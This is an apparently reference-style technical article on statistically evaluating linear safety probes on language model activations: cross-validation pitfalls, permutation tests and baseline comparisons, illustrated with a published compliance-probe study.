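# Testing whether a safety probe beats simple baselines on its own training data: out-of-fold scores and permutation tests

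## How a probe is scored and tested on the data that built it

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and outputs a score for some property that matters for safety, such as whether a user's request is harmful or whether a statement is false. Probes need little extra compute, since the model computes its internal state anyway and a linear probe adds only one weighted sum. But they do need labelled examples, which are often scarce, so researchers may have to use one set of a few hundred prompts both to train the probe and to evaluate it. They also need to compare the probe with a simpler method. If a dozen alarming words are enough to identify the unsafe prompts in a dataset, a high score for the probe is no evidence that reading the model's internal state was worthwhile.

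### Activations, probes and baselines

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, at each token position. These vectors commonly contain 4,096 numbers. A researcher typically picks one layer and one position, often the last token of the prompt, so each prompt becomes a single point in 4,096-dimensional space.

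A linear probe scores such a point x by a weighted sum, s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of 4,096 weights and b is a constant, the intercept. Logistic regression, the usual method, picks the w and b that make the training labels most probable, generally with a ridge penalty that keeps the weights small. A simpler method sets w to the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation vector of the unsafe prompts minus that of the safe prompts. With scores measured from the midpoint between the two averages, the sign of a score shows which class's average is nearer to x, so this method is equivalent to a nearest-centroid classifier.

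Simple baselines use only the text. A TF-IDF classifier counts how often each word (or short string of characters) occurs in a prompt and multiplies the count by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more prompts, typically something like log(N/n) for a word found in n of N prompts. A logistic regression then classifies the prompt from the weighted counts. A length baseline uses only the number of tokens or characters. It is worth including because harmful and harmless prompts can easily differ in length if one team wrote the harmful ones and another collected the harmless ones.

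All of these classifiers output a score, and the usual measure of how well scores separate two classes is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018, *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*). The AUC is the average over all pairs of one positive and one negative, where a pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 if it scores lower. For example, if two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that gives every example the same score gets 0.5, the chance level. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, adding the same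 constant to all of them doesn't change it, but cross-validation sometimes accidentally adds a constant to only some of them, which can change the AUC a lot.

### Why scores on the training data are worthless

A linear probe trained on 450 prompts with 4,096 activations each can reproduce any labelling of those prompts perfectly, provided the 450 vectors (xᵢ, 1) are linearly independent. It can do this by solving w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every prompt i, with yᵢ = +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. These are 450 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution for any labels. Some hyperplane therefore separates the two classes under each of the 2⁴⁵⁰ possible labellings, including random ones. The training AUC is 1 every time, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the activations have anything to do with harm.

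More data helps, but a hyperplane can still separate exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points in general position in this space, by a classical counting result. That is twice as many points as the probe has free parameters.

The difference-of-means direction can't be adjusted to fit each label, but its training score is hardly more trustworthy. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with 4,096 independent standard normal numbers per prompt, and 225 of the 450 prompts are labeled "unsafe" at random. Each prompt is included in its own class average, so its score includes its own squared length, about 4,096, divided by 225. This term is positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones. The average scores of the two classes therefore differ by about 36, with a standard deviation of about 6 within each class, and the training AUC exceeds 0.999. The coordinates of real activations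 are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

A TF-IDF classifier has the same problem, since 450 prompts easily contain more than 450 distinct words. A length baseline has a single weight, so it can barely overfit. Comparing training scores would therefore mostly measure how many free parameters each classifier has.

### Out-of-fold scores

The remedy is to score each prompt with a classifier that was not trained on it. K-fold cross-validation does this for every prompt. The steps below use 450 prompts, 225 of them unsafe, and K = 5.

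1. Cut the prompts at random into five folds of 90, each with 45 unsafe and 45 safe prompts. Prompts that belong together, such as a harmful request and its harmless rewording, form a group and go into the same fold.
2. Set fold 1 aside. From the other 360 prompts, compute the mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate, standardise the activations with them, and fit the probe.
3. Standardise the 90 prompts of fold 1 with the means and standard deviations from the 360, and score them with the fitted probe.
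4. Build the TF-IDF vocabulary and its weighting factors from the same 360 prompts, fit the baseline on them, and score the same 90.
5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside.

Every prompt gets one out-of-fold score from the probe and one from each baseline, using the same splits. The margin over each baseline is the probe's AUC minus that baseline's AUC, both calculated from these scores.

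The harm from skipping steps 2 and 4 varies. Means, standard deviations and word frequencies involve no labels, so computing them on all 450 prompts usually leaks little. Steps that use the labels can do more harm. If a researcher picks the 200 words most associated with unsafe prompts across the whole dataset and only then cross-validates, the labels of the held-out prompts have already influenced the training. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) cites earlier work in genetics where choosing genes on the full dataset made classifiers look better than they were. Choosing the model layer with the best AUC raises the same problem. It is safest to fit every step that depends on data using the training folds alone, for the baseline as well as the probe.

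### What cross-validation estimates

Five-fold cross-validation produces five probes. A researcher who wants a single probe to use will normally fit a sixth on all 450 prompts. The out-of-fold AUC is computed from the scores of the first five, so strictly it is not an estimate of the sixth probe's performance.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines the target of cross-validation most exactly, as the expected result on held-out data for a model fitted to m other observations, averaged over both the training samples and the held-out data. For the AUC, the unit of evaluation is a pair of one positive and one negative from the same fold, and the target depends on how many of each class the training set contains. In the running example, the target is the average AUC of probes trained on 180 unsafe and 180 safe prompts, so it describes the training procedure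 at a sample size of 360.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) examine how far a cross-validation estimate can differ from the performance of one particular fitted model. For ordinary least squares regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, they prove that the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the features are fixed. In that setting, cross-validation on a researcher's own dataset is no better a guide to their model's error than cross-validation on a different dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes. The theorem does not cover a penalised logistic probe, and the independence may not carry over in full, though earlier researchers had also observed that cross-validation tracks the error of the specific model only weakly. This matters little for comparing probes with baselines, because whether training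 on activations tends to beat training on word counts is a question about procedures, and Bates and colleagues note that a researcher comparing fitting algorithms may want the average error. Someone about to deploy one specific probe has more reason to want a separate test set.

Training on 360 prompts usually gives a slightly worse probe than training on all 450, so the out-of-fold estimate tends to be low. Bates and colleagues find that this bias is negligible when the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, but that it approaches a nonzero constant when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples and the number of folds is fixed. Probes with thousands of inputs and hundreds of prompts are closer to the second case. A length baseline has very little to learn and performs about as well with 360 prompts as with 450, so the probe's measured margin over it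 is probably a little too small. Using more folds reduces the bias but requires fitting more models. Error bars that treat the 450 results as independent also tend to be too narrow, because the folds share training data.

### Pooling scores and averaging AUCs

Five folds give five batches of scores, each from a different classifier, and there are two common ways to get a single AUC from them. Pooling puts all 450 scores in one list and computes one AUC over the 225 × 225 = 50,625 pairs of an unsafe and a safe prompt. Averaging computes an AUC within each fold and takes the mean, which uses only the 5 × 45 × 45 = 10,125 pairs that share a fold. Pooling uses five times as many pairs, but it is riskier because four fifths of them compare scores from different classifiers, and nothing in the training puts those scores on the same scale.

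Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give an example in which merging scores from different folds lowered the AUC. They ran four-fold cross-validation on a text classification task with 38 positive documents, 2.5% of the total. The AUCs of the folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%. When they merged the same scores into one list, the AUC fell to 80%. Each classifier ranked its own documents well, but two of the four had scores on a visibly shifted scale. Most of the papers in an informal survey by Forman and Scholz did not specify whether they had merged scores or averaged AUCs, and WEKA, a machine learning toolkit, merged in one of its interfaces and averaged in another.

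Random shifts between folds pull a pooled AUC towards 0.5. A systematic shift can push it below 0.5. The clearest case is leave-one-out cross-validation, where every example is its own fold and the AUC can only be computed by pooling. Suppose a dataset has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and a predictor ignores its input and outputs the share of positives in its training set. Holding out a positive leaves 9 positives among 19 examples, so the output is 9/19, or 0.474. Holding out a negative leaves 10 positives among 19, so the output is 10/19, or 0.526. Every negative scores higher than every positive, so the pooled AUC is 0, even though the predictor is at chance and should score 0.5.

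Real classifiers behave partly like this predictor. Parker and colleagues write the log-odds that a classifier assigns to an example as the sum of the evidence from the features and the log ratio of the class frequencies in the training set. A fold with more than its share of positives leaves fewer of them for training, which lowers the frequency term for every example in that fold. The evidence term outweighs this effect when the features are strong, but when they are weak the log-odds depend mostly on the frequency term. In simulations with ten folds on random data, they found pooled AUCs below 0.3.

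A penalty on the weights makes this bias worse, because it shrinks predictions towards the training base rate. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) gives a constructed example with 20 observations, 5 of them positive, and one noise variable as the input. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.17 for unpenalised logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression. In a medical dataset of 198 people, 29 with diabetes, the leave-one-out AUC was also lower with the ridge penalty (0.468) than without it (0.54), although other resampling methods gave the two models similar AUCs.

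When a probe is compared with a baseline, the bias falls on whichever classifier has the weaker signal and the heavier penalty, which is often the baseline. A length baseline on a dataset where length is uninformative behaves almost like the base-rate predictor. In the example with 20 prompts, a probe with a true AUC of 0.75 would appear to beat it by 0.75, when the true margin is 0.25. The difference-of-means probe may avoid the bias because it has no term for class frequencies. Parker and colleagues found no significant bias of this kind in the nearest-centroid classifier. A pooled comparison of a difference-of-means probe with a ridge-penalised word-count model can therefore put only the word-count model at a disadvantage.

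The error can also inflate the AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues describe another predictor that ignores its input. It outputs 1/p − 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives in the training set. With 10 of each in the full dataset, a held-out positive gets 1/9 − 1/10 and a held-out negative gets 1/10 − 1/9, so the pooled leave-one-out AUC is 1.

If every fold has the same number of positives and the same number of negatives, as in the running example, the base rate in training never changes and the base-rate predictor scores 0.5, as it should. Exact balance is not always possible (three examples per fold cannot split evenly between two classes), and Parker and colleagues measured some bias even from such small remainders. They recommend averaging per-fold AUCs, as do Forman and Scholz, which avoids the problem whatever the balance. But the per-fold AUCs are noisy when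 folds have few positives, and a fold with no positives has no AUC. O'Connell and Speiser also show that the noise from randomly assigning examples to folds grows with the number of folds, because fewer positive-negative pairs fall in the same fold.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation has neither defect. It holds out one positive and one negative at a time, trains on the rest and checks whether that one model ranks the positive above the negative. In a large simulation study, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, Airola and colleagues (2011) found it almost unbiased, with a variance as low as that of the best alternatives. Fitting a separate model for every pair takes 50,625 fits for 450 balanced prompts, though regularised least-squares models have efficient shortcuts. Five-fold cross-validation with averaged AUCs, repeated over many random splits, is a reasonable compromise.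 Geroldinger and colleagues recommend repeated five-fold cross-validation alongside leave-pair-out.

### The label permutation test

Suppose the out-of-fold AUC of a probe is 0.58. Whether a probe with no real signal could have reached that by luck depends on the number of prompts, the folds and the fitting method, and no simple formula covers the combination. The label permutation test replaces the formula with brute force. Shuffle the 450 labels among the prompts, keeping 225 of each kind. Run the whole procedure again as if the shuffled labels were real: cut the folds, standardise, fit the probes, score the held-out prompts, compute the AUC. Repeat this B times with fresh shuffles and count the number b of shuffled AUCs at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

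p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With B = 999 and no shuffled result as high as 0.58, p is 0.001. If 59 shuffled results are as high, p is 0.06. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a test of whether the classifier has found real class structure in the data. With five folds, the test takes 5,000 probe fits, but the language model has to process each prompt only once because activations do not depend on the labels.

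The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the labellings that chance could have produced. Leaving it out and using b/B is a common error. If the labels mean nothing, the real AUC is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking of real and shuffled results. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives from this how often b/B falls at or below a threshold. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.01, it does so 2 times in 101, about twice the intended rate. The ratio can also be exactly zero. In the paper's example, a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each will find about 30 p-values of zero when no gene has any effect, and no later correction for multiple tests can remove them. The same could happen to researchers who run probes for many concepts or layers.

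A dataset of 8 prompts, 4 of them unsafe, has only 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways to choose which four are labelled "unsafe", so every labelling can be checked. Suppose each prompt's score is its length, which requires no training, and all eight lengths differ. Each labelling has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt.

| Pairs in the right order | AUC | Labellings that do at least as well | p |
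|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 2 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 4 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 7 | 7/70 = 0.100 |

Even if the four unsafe prompts are the four longest, p cannot go below 1/70. Running more random shuffles does not lower this limit, because about one in 70 of them reproduces the real labelling. An AUC of 0.88 would be impressive with 450 prompts, but here its p-value is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

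For a trained probe, the smallest possible p is higher still, at 2/70. Swapping all the labels reverses the direction of a difference-of-means or logistic probe but leaves its out-of-fold AUC unchanged on the same folds, so the swapped labelling always ties with the real one. Phipson and Smyth make the corresponding correction for two-sided tests with equal groups, where the number of distinct outcomes halves. This limit doesn't matter in larger datasets, since 20 unsafe and 20 safe prompts already allow about 138 billion labellings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) explains that the formula is then exact if the shuffles are all distinct and differ from the real labelling. It is very slightly conservative if repeats can occur.

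### What the shuffle assumes

The argument about places in the ranking requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the labels leaves the joint distribution of prompts and labels unchanged. The null hypothesis is that labels have nothing to do with prompts, so the real labelling is one draw among equally likely ones. Whether all the labellings are equally likely depends on how the researcher collected the data. Suppose the 8 prompts are 4 pairs, each a harmful request and its harmless rewording. Every dataset of this design has exactly one unsafe prompt per pair, so most of the 70 labellings could never have occurred. The valid shuffles randomly keep or swap the two labels within each pair, which gives 2⁴ = 16 labellings. The smallest p-value the length score can get is then 1/16, or 0.0625, so a result that looked significant under free shuffling no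 longer is.

Exchangeability also requires that the procedure treat the real and shuffled labels identically. If the researcher balances the folds on the real labels and then reuses them for every shuffle, the shuffled labels will be out of balance across the folds. With a pooled AUC, the bias that Parker and colleagues describe then lowers the shuffled AUCs but not the real one, which makes p too small. Redrawing the folds for each shuffle by the same rule avoids this. Parker and colleagues also recommend using the shuffled AUCs to check the whole pipeline. The mean of the shuffled AUCs should be close to 0.5, and a clear departure is a sign of uncorrected bias.

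Reusing the out-of-fold scores and shuffling only the labels before recomputing the AUC is a different and weaker test than refitting the probe after each shuffle. It takes seconds, but it treats the scores as fixed, when each score depends on the labels of all the prompts in the other folds. The scores and labels are therefore not independent even if the activations are pure noise, so shuffling one against the other does not reproduce what happens under the null hypothesis.

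Shuffling the labels against fixed scores, instead of refitting after each shuffle, can give a badly misleading p-value. For example, the predictor that outputs 1/p − 1/n never uses its input, yet with 10 positives and 10 negatives its pooled leave-one-out AUC is 1. Only 1 of the 184,756 possible labellings gives an AUC that high with the scores fixed, so the shortcut yields a p-value of about 0.000005. If the predictor is refit after each shuffle, every shuffled AUC is also 1, because every shuffled dataset still has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and the p-value is 1. Balanced folds and averaged AUCs prevent this particular failure, but the shortcut still leaves out the chance variation from training. It is sound when the probe comes from one dataset and the labels under test come from another, independent one, because the scores are then fixed.

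### Chance, baselines and other data

A small p-value from the label permutation test is evidence that the probe beats chance, meaning that the activations and labels in this dataset are related in some way the probe can use. That relation may be shallow. If the unsafe prompts are longer, or more of them contain the word "bomb", the activations will very likely reflect it, and a probe that detects nothing else will easily pass the test, as will the TF-IDF classifier.

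Showing that the probe beats a baseline therefore requires a separate test. Comparing each classifier's p-value does not establish which is better, whether both are 0.001 or the probe's is 0.001 and the word-count baseline's is 0.08. The test should use the difference between their scores on the same folds and held-out prompts. Its null hypothesis should be that the two classifiers are equally good, even if both are well above chance. Shuffling the labels cannot test this hypothesis because it destroys the signal for both classifiers.

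Out-of-fold scores and permutation tests are even weaker evidence that the probe will work on other data. Each held-out fold comes from the same collection as the training folds, with the same authors, templates and labelling habits. A quirk that separates the classes throughout the collection raises every out-of-fold score, and a correctly run permutation test cannot rule it out. That quirk may be absent from the prompts the probe is later used on. Holding out entire source datasets is a better test, but it requires more than one dataset.

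## A compliance probe that beats random directions and ties with word counts

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe meant to detect, with little compute, text that describes a breach of a written rule, such as a company keeping personal data for longer than the rule allows. On the same held-out data, the probe easily beat random directions in activation space, a baseline for an uninformed choice of weights, but did no better than a TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word counts.

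### The Internal Compliance Score

Sadhu and colleagues call their probe the Internal Compliance Score. It is a difference-of-means direction. Most of the experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 2,048 activations at each of 17 depths (the input embedding and 16 layers). At each depth, they subtract the average last-token activations of the violating texts from those of the compliant texts, then scale the result to length 1. Compliant texts should therefore score higher than violating ones.

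The researchers fit the direction without an optimiser or a penalty, but they still have to choose a depth and, for yes-or-no decisions, a threshold. They therefore split the labelled pairs, each made of one compliant and one violating text, into four parts. They fit the direction on 40% of the pairs, pick the depth with the highest AUC on another 20%, set the threshold on a further 20%, and test once on the remaining 20%. Overlapping texts stay in the same part.

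Within a single domain, a direction fitted to ten pairs does almost as well as one fitted to the full training set. On OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 regulatory domains, directions fitted to ten random pairs per domain had a mean AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.952 for directions fitted to all the training pairs.

### What a random direction scores

To draw a random direction, a researcher generates 2,048 independent standard normal numbers and scales the vector to length 1. Its expected AUC is exactly 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUCs add up to 1. But a single random direction can have an AUC far from 0.5, and any selection step will favour directions that score well by chance.

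A rough calculation shows how far a random direction's AUC can be from 0.5. Let D be the distance between the two class averages, and R the typical distance of a text from its own class average. Along a random direction in d dimensions, the class averages differ by about zD/√d, where z is a standard normal number, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about R/√d. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUC is Φ(zD/(R√2)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, so it doesn't depend on d. When D is a tenth of R, 95% of random directions have AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55. When D equals R, the range is 0.08 to 0.92. Two classes that differ in style, length or topic can easily be that far apart, so a random direction may separate them well.

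Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a range almost that wide. Yen asked a model to split biographies, each containing a deliberately wrong year, into single claims. In 108 claims the model restored the true year from memory, and in 62 it copied the wrong one. A probe trained on a different dataset of conflicts between text and memory separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer, but 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 there. At layer 20 the probe scored 0.63, well inside the random range.

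The result also depended on how Yen drew the random directions. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the last layer had a p-value of 0.02 against directions drawn uniformly, but 0.15 against directions drawn with the covariance of the claims' activations. The second kind is harder to beat because it favours directions along which the claims vary most, and some of that variation is the difference between the classes. Beating uniform directions shows that the probe is better than a guess made without the data, but not that it is better than a guess that uses the activations' covariance without the labels.

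Other datasets give narrower ranges. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models when separating test prompts from ordinary chats. Symmetry guarantees an average of 0.5, so the informative result is the narrow spread around it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), random directions detected harmful requests with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.74, depending on the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined studies that report the largest |AUC − 0.5| over all layers. Taking the absolute value and taking the maximum both raise the score of an arbitrary direction, and a direction with no information about the concept reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score.

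Sadhu and colleagues account for selection with a "budget-matched null". They run 200 random directions through the same search over depths as the probe, keeping for each direction the depth with the best validation AUC. On OmniCompliance, these directions average 0.714 on the test texts. Selection raises this average above the 0.5 expected by chance. Suppose a random direction's AUC at each depth were either 0.3 or 0.7, independently and with equal probability. The best of 17 depths would then be 0.7 in all but one of 131,072 cases, and the test AUC would also be about 0.7 because the test and validation texts come from the same source. The probe's 0.952 therefore has to be compared with 0.714. On true/false statements and film reviews, random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 after the same search, so the null has to be measured separately for each dataset.

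### Eleven held-out distributions

Sadhu and colleagues used leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation as their main test of generalisation. They took labelled texts from 11 distributions (OmniCompliance, the finance, law and medicine parts of the TRIDENT benchmark, and seven safety datasets). For each distribution, they fitted a single direction to the other ten and used it to score the held-out texts. The last two columns below are differences computed from their published AUCs.

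| Held-out distribution | Probe | Random directions | TF-IDF | Probe − random | Probe − TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.538 | 0.523 | +0.245 | +0.260 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.737 | 0.587 | 0.836 | +0.150 | −0.099 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.865 | −0.006 | −0.316 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.917 | 0.627 | 0.937 | +0.290 | −0.020 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.546 | 0.674 | +0.160 | +0.032 |
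| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.549 | 0.725 | +0.159 | −0.017 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.685 | +0.110 | −0.046 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.512 | 0.661 | +0.182 | +0.033 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.559 | 0.623 | +0.159 | +0.095 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.550 | 0.777 | +0.190 | −0.037 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.574 | 0.703 | +0.246 | +0.117 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.557 | 0.728 | +0.171 | +0.0002 |

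With only ten training pairs in total, the probe's mean AUC was 0.556, the same as for random directions. Ten pairs from each source gave 0.707. The 0.728 comes from the full training pool, which holds between 2,850 and 3,010 examples according to the paper's split counts.

A sign-flip test, which is a permutation test for paired differences, can check whether the probe's lead over each baseline is more than luck. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is symmetric about zero, so a lead of 0.245 was as likely as a deficit of 0.245. The test keeps the sizes of the 11 differences and tries all 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the fraction of combinations whose mean is at least as high as the observed mean. It is exact at any sample size if the symmetry holds and the signs are independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026)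 relies on the same symmetry to compare two conditions.

The following p-values are this reference's own calculations from the rounded figures in the table. Against random directions, 10 of the 11 differences are positive. Only 2 of the 2,048 sign patterns give a sum at least as large: the observed pattern and the one that also makes the small negative difference on TRIDENT law positive. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/2,048, or about 0.001. Against TF-IDF, 5 of the 11 differences are positive, and all 11 sum to 0.002. Of the 2,048 patterns, 1,023 give a sum at least as large, so the p-value is 0.4995.

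Both p-values are approximate because the 11 results are not independent. Any two of the training pools share nine of their ten sources, so an unlucky batch of training texts could push many of the differences the same way. The three TRIDENT domains also share a benchmark, and Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 are versions of one dataset. Flipping the signs of related distributions together leaves 8 units and 256 possible sign patterns. The probe beats random directions in all 8 units, which gives p = 1/256, or about 0.004, while the p-value for the comparison with TF-IDF stays near one half. This grouping doesn't remove the dependence from shared training data. The random column is an average over many directions, so the test compares the probe with a typical one. Ranking the probe among the individual random directions would be stricter, but that requires their spread as well as their mean.

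With a p-value of one half, the probe could still be somewhat better or worse than the word counts. Its margin over TF-IDF has a standard deviation of 0.14 across the 11 distributions, so the standard error of the mean margin is about 0.043, and a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly −0.10 to +0.10. The probe did slightly better with larger models, averaging 0.761 on a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.758 on an 8-billion one. TF-IDF uses only the text, so its mean stays at 0.728 and the probe's margin becomes about 0.03. That is still less than one standard error if the margins vary as much as they did on the small model.

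### The reply that the tie is an average

Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge the tie but point out that it is an average over dissimilar cases. The probe leads by 0.26 on OmniCompliance, where they had reduced the word cues. They argue that TF-IDF matches the probe only on distributions where such cues remain. They conclude that where the two tie, the reasons to prefer the probe are that it needs little compute, has direct access to the monitored model and is easy to refit.

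The probe's lead on OmniCompliance is unlikely to be due to chance in which texts were in the test set. With 80 compliant and 80 violating test texts, the standard error of the difference is around 0.06 even if the two classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, so the lead is more than four standard errors. But OmniCompliance is only one of 11 distributions, and the largest gap in the table is TF-IDF's 0.316 lead on TRIDENT law. The mean margin would be −0.026 without OmniCompliance and +0.032 without TRIDENT law.

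A lack of word cues probably doesn't explain the lead either. Each OmniCompliance case originally included an outcome field, such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations", which gave away the label. The researchers deleted this field from every text they scored. A TF-IDF classifier trained on OmniCompliance still reaches 0.896 without it, so plenty of word cues remain. TF-IDF falls to 0.523 only when it is trained on the other ten distributions. The direction therefore carries over to OmniCompliance better than a vocabulary learned elsewhere does, which is an advantage for a monitor that will be used on new kinds of text.

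Removing word cues more thoroughly gave a different result. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, arranged so that each rule and each scenario appears once with each label. For example, one rule allows simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional ones below $5,000, and the other rule swaps the limits. Simplified checks on a $2,500 retail account therefore break the first rule but not the second. On these 800 cases, TF-IDF scores exactly 0.500 and the compliance probe, with its direction from OmniCompliance, scores 0.501. The task is much harder than spotting a text that sounds like a violation, so it isn't a fair test of every use of the probe, but it shows that removing word cues is not enough to give the probe an advantage.

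Another check provides some evidence in the probe's favour. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that word content, sentiment, length and entropy could predict, the remainder still had a mean AUC of 0.771 on OmniCompliance, compared with 0.587 for random directions given the same treatment. The activations seem to contain information about compliance beyond those features, though a richer text model might capture it too.

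### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

The same researchers audited seven public compliance benchmarks by training a bag-of-words model whose input excludes the rule in question. They call this model's AUC the lexical floor, and they call a benchmark degenerate if the floor is high and the probe's AUC does not significantly exceed it.

| Benchmark | Lexical floor | Probe | Random directions | Verdict of Sadhu and colleagues |
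|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.714 | Degenerate |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | 0.576 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.673 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.708 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.549 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.603 | Clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.530 | Clean |

By this count, four of the seven benchmarks are degenerate, including OmniCompliance, but the figures for OmniCompliance don't fit that verdict. The probe exceeds the floor on that benchmark by 0.056, beats the lexical model in 18 of 20 domains, and keeps a margin of 0.053 to 0.068 on all 12 language models tested. By the definition Sadhu and colleagues give, then, three of the seven are degenerate. Their verdict on OmniCompliance makes more sense if it refers to the labels, which they consider nearly determined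 by the wording of the scenarios, or to the larger set of baselines in their pre-registered test.

DynaBench shows that an out-of-fold score can be a poor guide to performance outside its own collection. The word-count model gets an AUC of 0.982 when cross-validated within the test set, but the same kind of model trained on the benchmark's official training set scores near chance on those test texts. The shortcut therefore exists only within the test set. Expert labelling did not prevent a shortcut in AIReg-Bench, where the documents' style reveals the label.

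The two clean benchmarks provide little evidence for the probe. On FlexBench it leads by 0.03, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the lead reverses under a looser definition of a violation. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed instructions about its form, a baseline that counts features of form matched or beat the probe in all seven categories.

### Choosing the strongest of several baselines

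Before running the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues committed to a stricter criterion for OmniCompliance. In at least 12 of the 20 domains, the probe had to beat the best of seven baselines, and the 95% bootstrap interval for the margin had to exclude zero after a correction for testing 20 domains. The baselines were TF-IDF, keywords, length, a sentiment lexicon, the model's own yes-or-no answer, a sentiment direction fitted to film reviews and a direction associated with refusing requests. The last two are also probes, trained on other labels, so scoring below them would not show that a simple text baseline is as good as the probe. The film-review direction was the strongest baseline in 14 domains.

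The probe passed in 11 domains, one fewer than required. An earlier count had been 13, but a filter on file names had silently dropped the film-review direction. One of those passes also depended on a rounding error. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, multiplies the 12th-smallest of 20 p-values by 20/12. That p-value was 0.03, so the product is exactly 0.05, which does not pass, but the computer had stored it as 0.0499….

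The probe missed this criterion but still outperformed the baselines on average. Its mean AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.925 for the best baseline in each domain, and it led in 17 of the 20 domains. A sign-flip test on the 20 published margins, again this reference's own calculation, gives a p-value of about 0.0004. That test evaluates the average margin across domains, while the criterion required separate significant results in most domains, some of which had only 16 test pairs. The margins are small, and the criterion correctly prevented a claim that the probe reliably beats every baseline in a typical domain.

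Taking the best baseline in each domain also puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the highest of several noisy AUCs is usually high partly by luck. If seven baselines all had a true AUC of 0.85, with independent errors of 0.04, the best of them would measure about 0.90 on average, and an equally good probe would appear to trail by 0.05. Errors on shared test texts are correlated, which reduces the effect. In Sadhu and colleagues' data, the probe's mean margin is 0.038 when the film-review direction is the baseline in every domain, compared with 0.027 against the best baseline in each. Some of that difference arises because the best baseline really does vary by domain.

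A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the baseline on the training folds and comparing the probe with only that baseline on the held-out texts. Alternatively, the researcher can test the probe against each baseline and claim that it beats them all only if every test is significant. This claim needs no correction for the number of baselines, because it can be wrong only if some baseline is at least as good as the probe and the test against that baseline gives a false positive. A claim that the probe beats at least one of seven baselines does need a correction, because a false positive in any of the seven tests could produce it.

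### Why shuffled labels cannot test a margin

Shuffling the labels, refitting both classifiers and recording the margin each time tests only whether the data and labels are independent, which is the null hypothesis given in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017). Rejecting that hypothesis does not show which classifier is better.

The shuffled margins are also too widely spread. With 225 unsafe and 225 safe prompts, a chance-level AUC has a standard error of about 0.027, so the margin between two unrelated chance-level classifiers has a standard error of about 0.039. For two good classifiers with AUCs near 0.95, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.011, and so does their margin if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A margin of 0.03 between them would then be nearly three standard errors, but it would be less than one standard error in the shuffled distribution.

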